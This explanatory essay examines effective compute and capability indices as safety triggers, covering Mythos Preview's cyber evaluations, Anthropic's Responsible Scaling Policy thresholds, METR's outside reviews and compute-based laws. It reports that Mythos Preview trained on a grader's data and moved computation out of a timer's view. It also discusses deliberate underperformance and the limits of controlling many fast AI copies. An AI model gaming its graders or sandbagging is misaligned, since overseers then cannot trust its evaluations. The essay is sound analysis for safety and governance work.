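A general score is even less reliable as a warning about one specific skill. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. To check whether the model was really such a leap, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

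A general index can hide most of a model's lead in one field. If cybersecurity had a tenth of the weight, a model seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity and exactly on trend in everything else would be only about three weeks ahead overall, which is too little to prompt extra safety tests. Test loss would probably show even less of the lead, because a rare skill barely affects it.

Even cybersecurity benchmarks did not clearly show Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 at first. Some people concluded it was no better because they had seen results for an early version, while others relied on tests that both models had nearly saturated. The difference became clear only with newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which models try to turn known software weaknesses into working attacks.

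"Cybersecurity" is too broad a category for some purposes. An attacker has to find a weakness and then exploit it, and Epoch AI's index mostly measures skill at exploiting weaknesses. No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find weaknesses in source code, so the researchers used real-world evidence instead. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

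These results may be weaker evidence of a leap than they appear, because the initiative included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a heavily audited code library that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting weaknesses, but much less clearly an advance in finding them on a fixed budget. Field data are closer to real impact than benchmark scores are, but they reflect both what a model can do and how heavily people use it.

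In the October 8, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart pointed readers to Epoch AI data on how advancing cyber capabilities affect people's lives, which showed that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. This could mean that defenders used the new models faster than attackers did, that companies restricted access to the most dangerous skills, or that criminals hadn't caught up yet. The number of incidents doesn't show which explanation is right, but it supports Heim and Koessler's view that a model's capability and its risk are separate quantities.

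### Bounded and unbounded metrics

The choice of metric also affects whether a dangerous skill seems likely to spread. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training compute grows exponentially, with one whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better methods and cheaper hardware, so effective compute grows for both, but it grows faster for the frontier developer. Let a be the yearly growth factor for the fixed-budget developer, b the larger factor for the frontier developer, and C₀ the effective compute from which both start. If P(C) is the performance that a model with effective compute C reaches on some metric, then the gap after t years is:

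gap = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever the growth rates and the starting point. Any other metric is "mighty", even if the gap stays constant instead of widening. The definitions apply only to metrics that change smoothly with compute and never get worse as compute grows.

Every metric with an upper bound is meek. Performance can't fall or exceed the bound, so it must level off, and both developers approach the same level. The frontier developer gets close first and then has almost no room to improve. This applies to any benchmark with a maximum score of 100%, and to loss, which has a lower bound.

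An unbounded metric is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. Formally, P(C) / log log C must approach zero as C grows. (The proof also assumes that the metric's growth relative to log log C eventually stops alternating between speeding up and slowing down.)

The double logarithm comes from the exponential growth in compute. The logarithm of bᵗ × C₀ is t log b + log C₀, and for the other developer it is t log a + log C₀. Over time, the ratio of these logarithms approaches the constant log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, so if a metric grew exactly like log log C, the gap between the two developers would level off.

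This dividing line is extremely low. With natural logarithms, log log C rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Hardly anyone would use a metric that grows more slowly, so in practice the main question is whether the metric has a ceiling. The classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although the gap on a meek metric then takes longer to close.

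#### One trend, two conclusions

As a model improves, one metric of a skill can keep growing while another metric of the same skill approaches its maximum. Suppose a model works through a task in steps and gets each one wrong with probability ε. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69/ε, which has no upper limit as ε falls. At a 1% error rate, that is about 69 steps, and halving the error rate twice raises it to 138 and then 277. On a task with exactly ten steps, the same improvements raise the success rate from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, which is close to the maximum of 100%.

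Fogelson and colleagues compare frontier developers with a fixed-budget developer using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They extend the frontier trend and add a slower one for the fixed-budget developer that meets it at GPT-4. The gap in time horizon keeps growing, but when they use the same trends to calculate success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours, the gaps open and then close. They describe these figures as stylized estimates, not forecasts.

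A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose two developers start with models that have a time horizon of one hour. One keeps its training compute fixed but improves its methods, so its effective compute grows tenfold a year. The other makes the same improvements and also increases its training compute fivefold a year, so its effective compute grows 50-fold a year. Suppose also that each tenfold rise in effective compute triples the time horizon and raises the log odds of completing a given task by 2.

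| Years | Time horizon, fixed compute | Time horizon, frontier | Success on a four-hour task, fixed compute | Success on a four-hour task, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 7% | 7% |
| 1 | 3 hours | 6.5 hours | 37% | 71% |
| 2 | 9 hours | 42 hours | 81% | 99% |
| 3 | 27 hours | 270 hours | 97% | 99.95% |

After three years, the frontier developer is 243 hours ahead on one metric and three percentage points ahead on the other, although both metrics describe the same models.

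Effective compute is an unbounded metric. In the example, the frontier model has 125 times the effective compute of its rival after three years, and the ratio will keep growing. The gap in benchmark scores is closing, but converting the scores into effective compute produces a gap that widens. This is useful for measuring research progress, but it could mislead someone worried about misuse, who might assume that a model 125-fold behind the frontier is harmless even though it completes the four-hour task 97% of the time. Anyone who publishes effective compute for a dangerous skill should also give the raw success rate next to it.

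The raw success rate can mislead in the other direction. The weaker model in the example fails 3% of the time and the stronger one about 0.05%, or 64 times less often. Someone who checks each piece of work will barely notice the difference, but it matters a great deal to someone who runs thousands of tasks without supervision, who should track the error rate on a logarithmic scale, which is unbounded. Fogelson and colleagues advise deciding what an improvement is worth in practice before choosing the metric, because the choice can determine whether the gap appears to close.

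Their result describes only the long run, and the gap on a bounded metric usually grows before it shrinks. In the example, the gap in success rates reaches 34 points after a year. The result also assumes that everyone benefits from better methods. If the leading companies keep theirs secret, other developers will take longer to catch up, though Fogelson and colleagues show that they still do as long as some shared progress continues. Finally, the result assumes that both developers are on the same curve. A developer without good training data for some skill might level off well below the frontier however much compute it has.

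### Fixed thresholds and moving opponents

Some harms need only a fixed level of skill. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon. Once a model can do the task reliably, further improvement adds little danger. The natural metric is the success rate on that task, which is bounded, so developers with modest budgets should eventually have models with the skill. Restricting a country's access to chips will then delay its developers from reaching that level but not prevent it.

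Recent evidence on cybersecurity fits this pattern. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about the same as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it. A month later, Bogaart and colleagues reported that one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each in a controlled test. It worked out the weaknesses from patches that hadn't yet reached users.

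For threshold harms, an analyst should estimate when a model with a given budget will cross the threshold. The frontier's lead in effective compute matters only because it affects how long the rest of the world has to prepare.

Contests between attackers and defenders work differently, because the opponent also improves. Game-playing programs are the simplest example. Players' strengths are often expressed so that a player's chance of winning is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, which means the chance can't exceed 100% however strong the player becomes. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the extra compute of a supercomputer makes hardly any difference against the champion, though it still makes a difference against another chess program.

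Suppose the growth rates are those in the previous example, strength grows as the square root of effective compute, and a fixed-budget attacker starts with an even chance of success. After three years, the attacker has improved by the same amount whatever the defence, but its chance of success is 97% against a defence that never changes and 8% against a defender who uses frontier models.

The Firefox attacks were of the first kind, since they targeted versions without the patch. Faster patching would make the target move, which may be a better use of a defender's time than trying to hold back the attacker's model. Epoch AI similarly thinks companies would have to patch software much faster if Mythos Preview's skills became widely available.

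Real contests are more complicated than chess. Fogelson and colleagues note that attack and defence needn't depend on the same skills. One model may be better at finding weaknesses and another at repairing them, so no single metric can show who benefits. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index explicitly tests defence. In a winner-takes-all contest, such as a bid for a contract, even a tiny lead can decide who gets the whole prize, so a small gap on a bounded metric can still matter a great deal. The analyst should measure attack and defence separately, at the budgets each side is likely to have, and then test them against each other where possible.

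Risk can also grow while the rate of bad behaviour falls. Suppose the share of tests in which a model misbehaves halves each year, but models become capable enough that each incident does three times as much damage. Expected harm then rises by 50% a year while the benchmark shows steady improvement. Fogelson and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that expected harm may be a better metric for misalignment than frequency, but it requires estimating the damage per incident, which is much harder than counting failures.

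### What a tenfold increase might buy

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to explain what a figure for effective compute means in human terms. He calls the post more speculative than his usual ones. He wants to know how much stronger AI systems would become in the first year after they take over AI research completely, and his median guess is that effective compute would rise a millionfold in that year.

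Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold rise in effective compute would let a developer run three times as many copies of the model, make each one 1.25 times as fast, and improve its quality by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession, all at the same time. A developer could also choose a different mix, such as a smarter model with fewer copies.

Greenblatt also offers a version based on rank, in which a tenfold rise improves a model's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20. The two versions soon give different results. In a profession of two million people, someone three standard deviations above the mean ranks about 2,700th. A model at that level would move to 135th with a 20-fold improvement in rank, but to about 27th with a gain of 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt prefers standard deviations for levels beyond the best humans but thinks rank may work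 better near the top of the human range.

The figure of 1.2 combines several rough comparisons. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam, and Greenblatt estimates that it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models each improved by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a mathematics contest, with roughly ten times more compute each time. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans, to which Greenblatt gives little weight, suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4.

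Even the exam results alone imply anything from about 0.3 to 1.9 standard deviations per tenfold rise in compute, depending on the exam and the assumed compute difference. Over a millionfold rise, the total is between 2 and 11 standard deviations. The lower figure would be a modest step beyond the best human experts, and the upper one would be far outside anything in human experience.

More fundamentally, these comparisons use different kinds of effective compute. Greenblatt means the scale of pretraining for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but for the reasoning models he means reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, the same subjects used to test them. A tenfold rise in one isn't equivalent to a tenfold rise in the other, so the average of the two doesn't apply to any particular reference metric. The results also come from exams and contests, and Epoch AI's experience with its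 own tasks suggests that gains in ordinary work would be smaller.

Extrapolating beyond the best humans adds more guesswork. Redwood Research acknowledges in its post that extra ability may bring steeply diminishing returns in some fields, and that AI systems may be far better than people at some parts of a job while only matching them at others. The estimate is best used as a rough guide to magnitudes and shouldn't be used to set a safety threshold.

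Greenblatt's scenario may be most useful for separating the quality of AI systems from their speed and number. Nearly all reference metrics score one copy of a model on one task, so they don't show how many copies a company can run. In the scenario, the millionfold rise turns 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed into 20 million working at 200 times human speed, and Greenblatt thinks people would probably be unable to control them. He thinks systems four standard deviations above the human range might just barely be controllable, with extensive human auditing and strict limits on their speed and number. A risk assessment that starts from effective compute should therefore also state how many copies the developer can run and how fast they work.

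## Using the metric as a trigger in safety policies and law

Anthropic has used effective compute in its Responsible Scaling Policy to decide when a new model needs a full round of safety tests and when AI progress as a whole has become dangerously fast. The company publishes each version of the policy with a changelog, so outsiders can see how the policy's use of the metric has changed.

### The fourfold testing trigger

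In Anthropic's early definition, which Larsen quotes, a model's effective compute was roughly the compute its training would have required without any advances in pretraining or fine-tuning methods. The company planned to track it with a measure such as loss on a test set, and to run safety tests after every fourfold rise, or every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning. It also wanted a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it was testing and a dangerous level, which would cover the fourfold rise between tests with a little to spare.

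Anthropic dropped the buffer first. To set one, a company has to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would do on tests of dangerous skills, but scores on such tests can stay near zero and then climb with little warning. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. The new version of its policy, which removed the sixfold figure, also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well.

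Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first compared each model with the last fully tested one. A model needed full tests if it was "notably more capable", which meant at least 4× the effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques. Comparing with the last model tested rather than the last one released was a good choice, because a series of small improvements would still eventually trigger full tests.

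Anthropic also changed the metric, and now planned to track a pretrained model's performance on a weighted mix of datasets related to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science. This suited the purpose better than loss on ordinary text. But the policy did not specify the datasets or their weights, and Anthropic called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace it.

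For post-training, the policy counted calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate the gains more precisely. Companies can't manipulate calendar time, but it doesn't reflect how quickly a model improves. Suppose a company discovers reasoning training a month after its last full tests, and the gain is ninefold, as Epoch AI estimated for o1 on GPQA. The pretrained model hasn't changed, so its effective compute on the planned metric is still 1×, and the six-month limit won't require new tests for another five months. Under version 2.2, full tests before then would have depended on the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy and could order them at any time.

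Anthropic also used a 1× rule. If a model needed stricter security than the company had in place, Anthropic would pause the training of any other model that matched the first one's effective compute. Two training runs with identical settings can differ by about 6.5% in effective compute when measured by loss, so near the 1× boundary, chance alone could decide whether training stops. A model at 0.8× in pretraining could also overtake the first model later through better post-training.

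### A baseline of 35-fold a year

Version 2.2 also had a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic would have crossed it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose in one year, or looked set to rise, by as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. The company estimated the average rise at 35-fold a year:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic progress) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

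Two such years multiply to about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

The three factors were measured in different ways. The 4.2 comes from estimates of the operations used to train frontier models, and the 2.8 is the loss-based rate from Ho and colleagues. The 3 is an informal estimate of gains that mostly don't affect loss, so it must refer to performance on tasks of some kind. Their product therefore doesn't describe progress on any single metric, and nobody could have tested whether the 1,000-fold mark had been reached.

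Squaring the baseline also magnifies any error in it. If the post-training factor were 2, the baseline would be 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold. If the factor were 5, the baseline would be 59-fold and the threshold about 3,500-fold. An informal guess could therefore change the threshold by a factor of six, and crossing that threshold would have required security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the model.

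Anthropic could avoid the calculation as long as its models couldn't handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company considered that failure enough to rule out dramatic acceleration. Tests of this kind soon stopped helping, and Anthropic needed another way to judge the pace of progress. By April 2026, it reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model exceeded the company's thresholds for top human performance on all the automated research tasks it had used to rule out dangerous capability.

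### Doubled progress in "aggregate capabilities"

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers asked whether that meant progress in AI capabilities or in researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, provides two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling in the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities". Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account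 for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further if it continues.

Anthropic's policy now mentions effective compute only in a footnote. In the footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for growth of about 81-fold. This is far below the 1,000-fold figure in version 2.2, but Anthropic offers it as an illustration, not as an estimate of the real baseline.

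In this example, AI researchers may have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. If compute keeps growing threefold a year, efficiency has to rise 27-fold for effective compute to grow 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers may face this case because they will probably speed up algorithms sooner than they speed up the construction of chip factories.

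Anthropic has also dropped the fourfold testing trigger. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't give a number for that phrase, so critics can only disagree with the company's judgement. The old number gave them something to check, although it was less precise than it looked because so much about the metric was undecided.

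Anthropic concedes in its changelog that the acceleration threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on December 2, 2026.

### Anthropic's own capability index

To measure the trend, Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It uses the same statistical method to estimate each model's capability from many benchmarks, but most of the benchmarks are internal. The version in the Mythos Preview card covers hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few models and benchmarks overlap between the two datasets, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

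Anthropic takes the best score for each of its models, across settings such as longer or shorter reasoning, and keeps only the models that set a new record. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as many points per year after the breakpoint as before it. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

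A wide range is to be expected, because with the latest breakpoint the second line depends on little more than two models, and an error in either score changes the slope a lot. Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also repeated the analysis as of each past release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic worried most about the selection of benchmarks, since a different but equally reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

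Most of the range is above 2, yet Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. It gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

- **Human research explained the gains it could identify.** The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive.
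- **The index looks backwards.** The bend in the trend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show how much that model will speed up the development of its successors.
- **Productivity isn't progress.** Staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold on average, but research also needs compute for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds progress up by a factor of only about 1.3.
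- **Early success stories shrank.** When the company followed up claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, the contributions turned out to be smaller or less independent than they had first seemed.

The first reason matters more, and outsiders can't check it. The second is correct, but it applies to every model on the day of its release, so an index of this kind can only detect acceleration late. The deciding factor, however, was the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment, based on talking with staff and watching their work, that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

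Anthropic meant the index mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasoned that if the trend hadn't bent, AI couldn't be speeding up progress much. This doesn't quite follow, because AI could be speeding up progress a great deal while something else, such as a shortage of compute, slowed it by the same amount. Version 3.4 excludes that case by defining the threshold so that steady progress doesn't meet it, however much slower progress would have been without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the two effects may continue to cancel out. That is fair, but if the shortage ended, the acceleration could appear suddenly.

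### When doubling the index doubles effective compute growth

Anthropic gives its example of doubling in effective compute but measures progress in index points. The example and the measurement agree only if the index is linear in the logarithm of compute, as the usual conversion with slope k assumes. Under that assumption, if the score rises by s points a year, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(s/k) a year. Doubling s squares that factor, so 9-fold annual growth becomes 81-fold.

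Epoch AI's public index has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. With a k of 6.5, this means effective compute has grown 8.6-fold a year, and double the pace in index points would mean 74-fold growth. With a k of 4, the figures are 33-fold and 1,100-fold. By coincidence, the first pair is close to the example in version 3.4, and the second is close to the baseline and threshold in version 2.2. Both values of k are plausible, but the doubled pace would have crossed the version 2.2 threshold only with a k of 4. With a k of 6.5, it would have missed the threshold by more than a factor of ten.

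A ratio of slopes avoids this problem if k is the same in both periods, because k then cancels out. If k fell from 6.5 to 4.5 as models improved, a slope ratio of only 1.4 would mean that the logarithm of effective compute was growing twice as fast. If k instead rose from 6.5 to 9, the ratio would have to reach 2.8 to indicate the same doubling. Evidence from Llama models suggests that k may have fallen. If so, a slope ratio understates the acceleration in effective compute. The evidence is too limited to justify correcting the ratio, but it is a good reason not to give much weight to the difference between 1.9 and 2.1.

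### From Mythos Preview to the November 2026 decision

The next models seemed to follow the trend. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's ability, but METR thought the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to speed up research as "in line with current trends". These statements offer limited reassurance, because if the trend bent upwards with Mythos Preview, a model that stays on the new trend continues the acceleration.

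The dispute was over a small difference. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

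METR's broader assessment, published on November 5, found a 1.9-fold acceleration on the AECI since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall estimate as roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, that interval corresponds to annual growth of between 17-fold and 729-fold, which is too wide a range to apply an 81-fold threshold with confidence.

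People therefore reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with the wording of version 3.4 and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, though unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. In the model's card, dated November 9, Anthropic stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

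Zinner points out that both documents can be accurate, since the card describes one model, while the filing is about the company's direction. Acting on expectations also makes sense when the available measure is designed to lag. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic hasn't explained which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

The practical effect is smaller than under version 2.2, which would have required much stronger security. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and systematic alignment tests, but it treats the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't commit to following them on its own. One firm consequence is outside review of heavily redacted risk reports that cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models it concludes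 have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold because of models that don't exist yet, it is unclear whether any current model qualifies.

### OpenAI's and Google's triggers

OpenAI's early policy had two triggers, a twofold increase in effective compute and a "major algorithmic breakthrough", but didn't define effective compute. Google's trigger was a sixfold increase. How often such triggers go off depends as much on the metric as on the multiple. The table uses all three factors in Anthropic's old baseline, then leaves out post-training, which a loss-based metric would mostly miss.

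| Trigger | Months between tests, all three factors (35× a year) | Months between tests, without post-training (12× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 4× (Anthropic) | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 6× (Google) | 6.0 | 8.7 |

Anthropic's fourfold trigger on a loss-based metric would go off less often than Google's sixfold trigger on a metric that included post-training. Comparing the multiples alone would therefore give the wrong idea of which company was more cautious.

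Both companies dropped their multiples in 2025. OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, published that April, covers every frontier model the company plans to release and agents that substantially advance the frontier, including some used only internally. Google committed to testing its most powerful models regularly, and allowed for more frequent tests if progress sped up. A rule tied to releases is easy to understand and check, because everyone can see when a company releases a model. It works less well for models that a company uses internally for months before release, because someone still has to decide how large an advance must be to count as substantial.

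### Larsen's case for using benchmark scores

Larsen proposes a simpler trigger, in which a company would run its thorough tests whenever a model gained five points on a cheap benchmark such as MMLU or GPQA, instead of after every twofold rise in effective compute. He thinks this would be clearer, and more reliable when model designs change. In his example, effective compute is measured against a baseline of old LSTM networks. If their performance curve levels off, switching to transformers could look like a millionfold gain in effective compute even if the new model is only slightly better. He also expects trouble with systems that are better at reasoning than their predecessors but worse at recalling facts.

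Larsen is right that the conversion adds a baseline, a curve and assumptions that a company could do without. But a fixed number of points is a poor unit because the same gain corresponds to different amounts of compute at different scores. On the logistic curve used earlier for single benchmarks, a rise from 50% to 55% corresponds to 1.26 times the compute, and a rise from 90% to 95% to 2.4 times. Between 5% and 95%, testing after every five-point gain would mean 18 rounds, while testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute would mean about five. Above 95%, the five-point rule could never trigger again. MMLU and GPQA were sensible suggestions when Larsen wrote, but the best models now score too close to the maximum on both.

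A trigger set in index points would keep most of the advantages of his proposal. The steps are more even, harder benchmarks can replace old ones, and nobody has to know k. A fourfold rise in effective compute equals 9 points on Epoch AI's index if k is 6.5 and 5.5 points if k is 4. A company could choose a figure in that range and publish it. Anthropic reports index scores directly, but it hasn't set a number of points that would require new tests.

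A commenter on Larsen's post asked why companies shouldn't use actual FLOP, since it is a matter of fact. Larsen replied that a large algorithmic improvement could make two models with equal FLOP differ widely in capability, and that a threshold should be tied as closely as possible to the risk. He added that neither raw nor effective compute predicts which abilities a model will have. A dangerous ability could appear within a single fourfold step. His own proposal has the same weakness, since a model could also acquire a dangerous skill while gaining four points on a general benchmark. Any trigger that is easy to measure needs a second rule that allows tests when a dangerous ability is suspected, as the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion did.

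### Gaming and deliberate underperformance

Larsen concedes the obvious objection to his proposal, that benchmarks are easier to game than FLOP counts. But he notes that effective compute based on a benchmark has the same problem, because a developer could let the model do badly on that benchmark and then report no increase. Converting scores to effective compute can even make the problem worse, because near the top of the curve, one extra wrong answer in a hundred more than halves a model's effective compute.

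Underperformance can also be accidental. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to use versions of a model without the safety training that might hide its abilities, and to fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. These requirements help against careless testing and deliberate underperformance by the model, but they do little if the company doesn't want to find dangerous capabilities.

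Models can distort their own scores. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it found that in a forecasting task, the model had located the data the grader would use and trained on it. In another task, the model had moved the computation to a place where the timer wouldn't count it. Anthropic excluded those attempts. An inflated score makes a simple testing trigger go off early, which is fairly harmless. The effect on a trend depends on which models have inflated scores. If the older ones do, acceleration will look smaller than it is.

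Each metric can be manipulated in its own way and requires different information to check:

| Metric | How a company could keep the figure low | What an outsider needs to check it | What the company may want to keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Leave out teacher models, artificial data or later training | Number of chips, their speed and running time | The size and cost of the run |
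| Test loss | Choose favourable test text, or rely on post-training instead of longer pretraining | The model's token probabilities, unseen text and the baseline's curve | Training recipes behind the baseline |
| Single benchmark | Use weak prompts or a small inference budget, or train the model to do worse | Private tasks and permission to fine-tune the model | The model's full reasoning |
| Capability index | Choose which benchmarks count and where the trend starts | All the scores and the fitting code | Internal benchmarks and unreleased models |

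An index that combines hundreds of tests is hard to lower through any one of them. It is more vulnerable to the choices of whoever builds it. On the Mythos Preview data, changing only the breakpoint moved the slope ratio from just under the threshold to more than twice the threshold. A company could remove much of this discretion by setting the benchmarks, the breakpoint rule and the threshold before it trains the next model.

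### Outside verification and trade secrets

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how much an evaluator depends on the company. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. An evaluator with this much access can spot inconsistent claims but doesn't have time to rerun all the benchmarks.

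With more access, METR (2026) made stronger criticisms. It found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small survey of staff. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report depended heavily on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

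METR saw much more for the November study but could publish little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This concern is serious, since a list of the techniques that most improved a model's effective compute would be valuable to any competitor. It also makes companies least willing to publish the evidence needed to explain a rise in the metric.

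Under version 3.4, Anthropic may redact trade secrets from its public reports, but in a required outside review, the reviewer sees nearly everything and comments on whether the redactions were justified. Reviewers can't disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, so the public may never see even raw training compute, the easiest figure to verify. The arrangement seems the best available, and METR's review showed its value by bringing out the difference between "less than a factor of 2" and 1.97. The arrangement's weakness is that the company chooses the reviewers, though an independent trust must approve them.

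### Why the law counts operations

Laws avoid most of these difficulties by using raw FLOP. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, from the chips it has booked and the time it plans to run them. Under the EU's AI Act, it has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute can't be known that early, because it depends on testing the trained model. Legislators would also have to write a metric, a baseline and a fitting method into the law, and developers could dispute each of them in court. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against effective compute mainly because it is hard to standardize and check from outside. Anthropic's experience supports them, since the company found its own threshold hard to put into practice even with full access to its data.

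The main state laws of 2025 still measured training compute in operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same number along with a cost threshold, and also covered some models distilled from larger ones. Both laws are meant to include compute that a count of pretraining alone would miss, but neither adjusts for how efficiently a developer used that compute.

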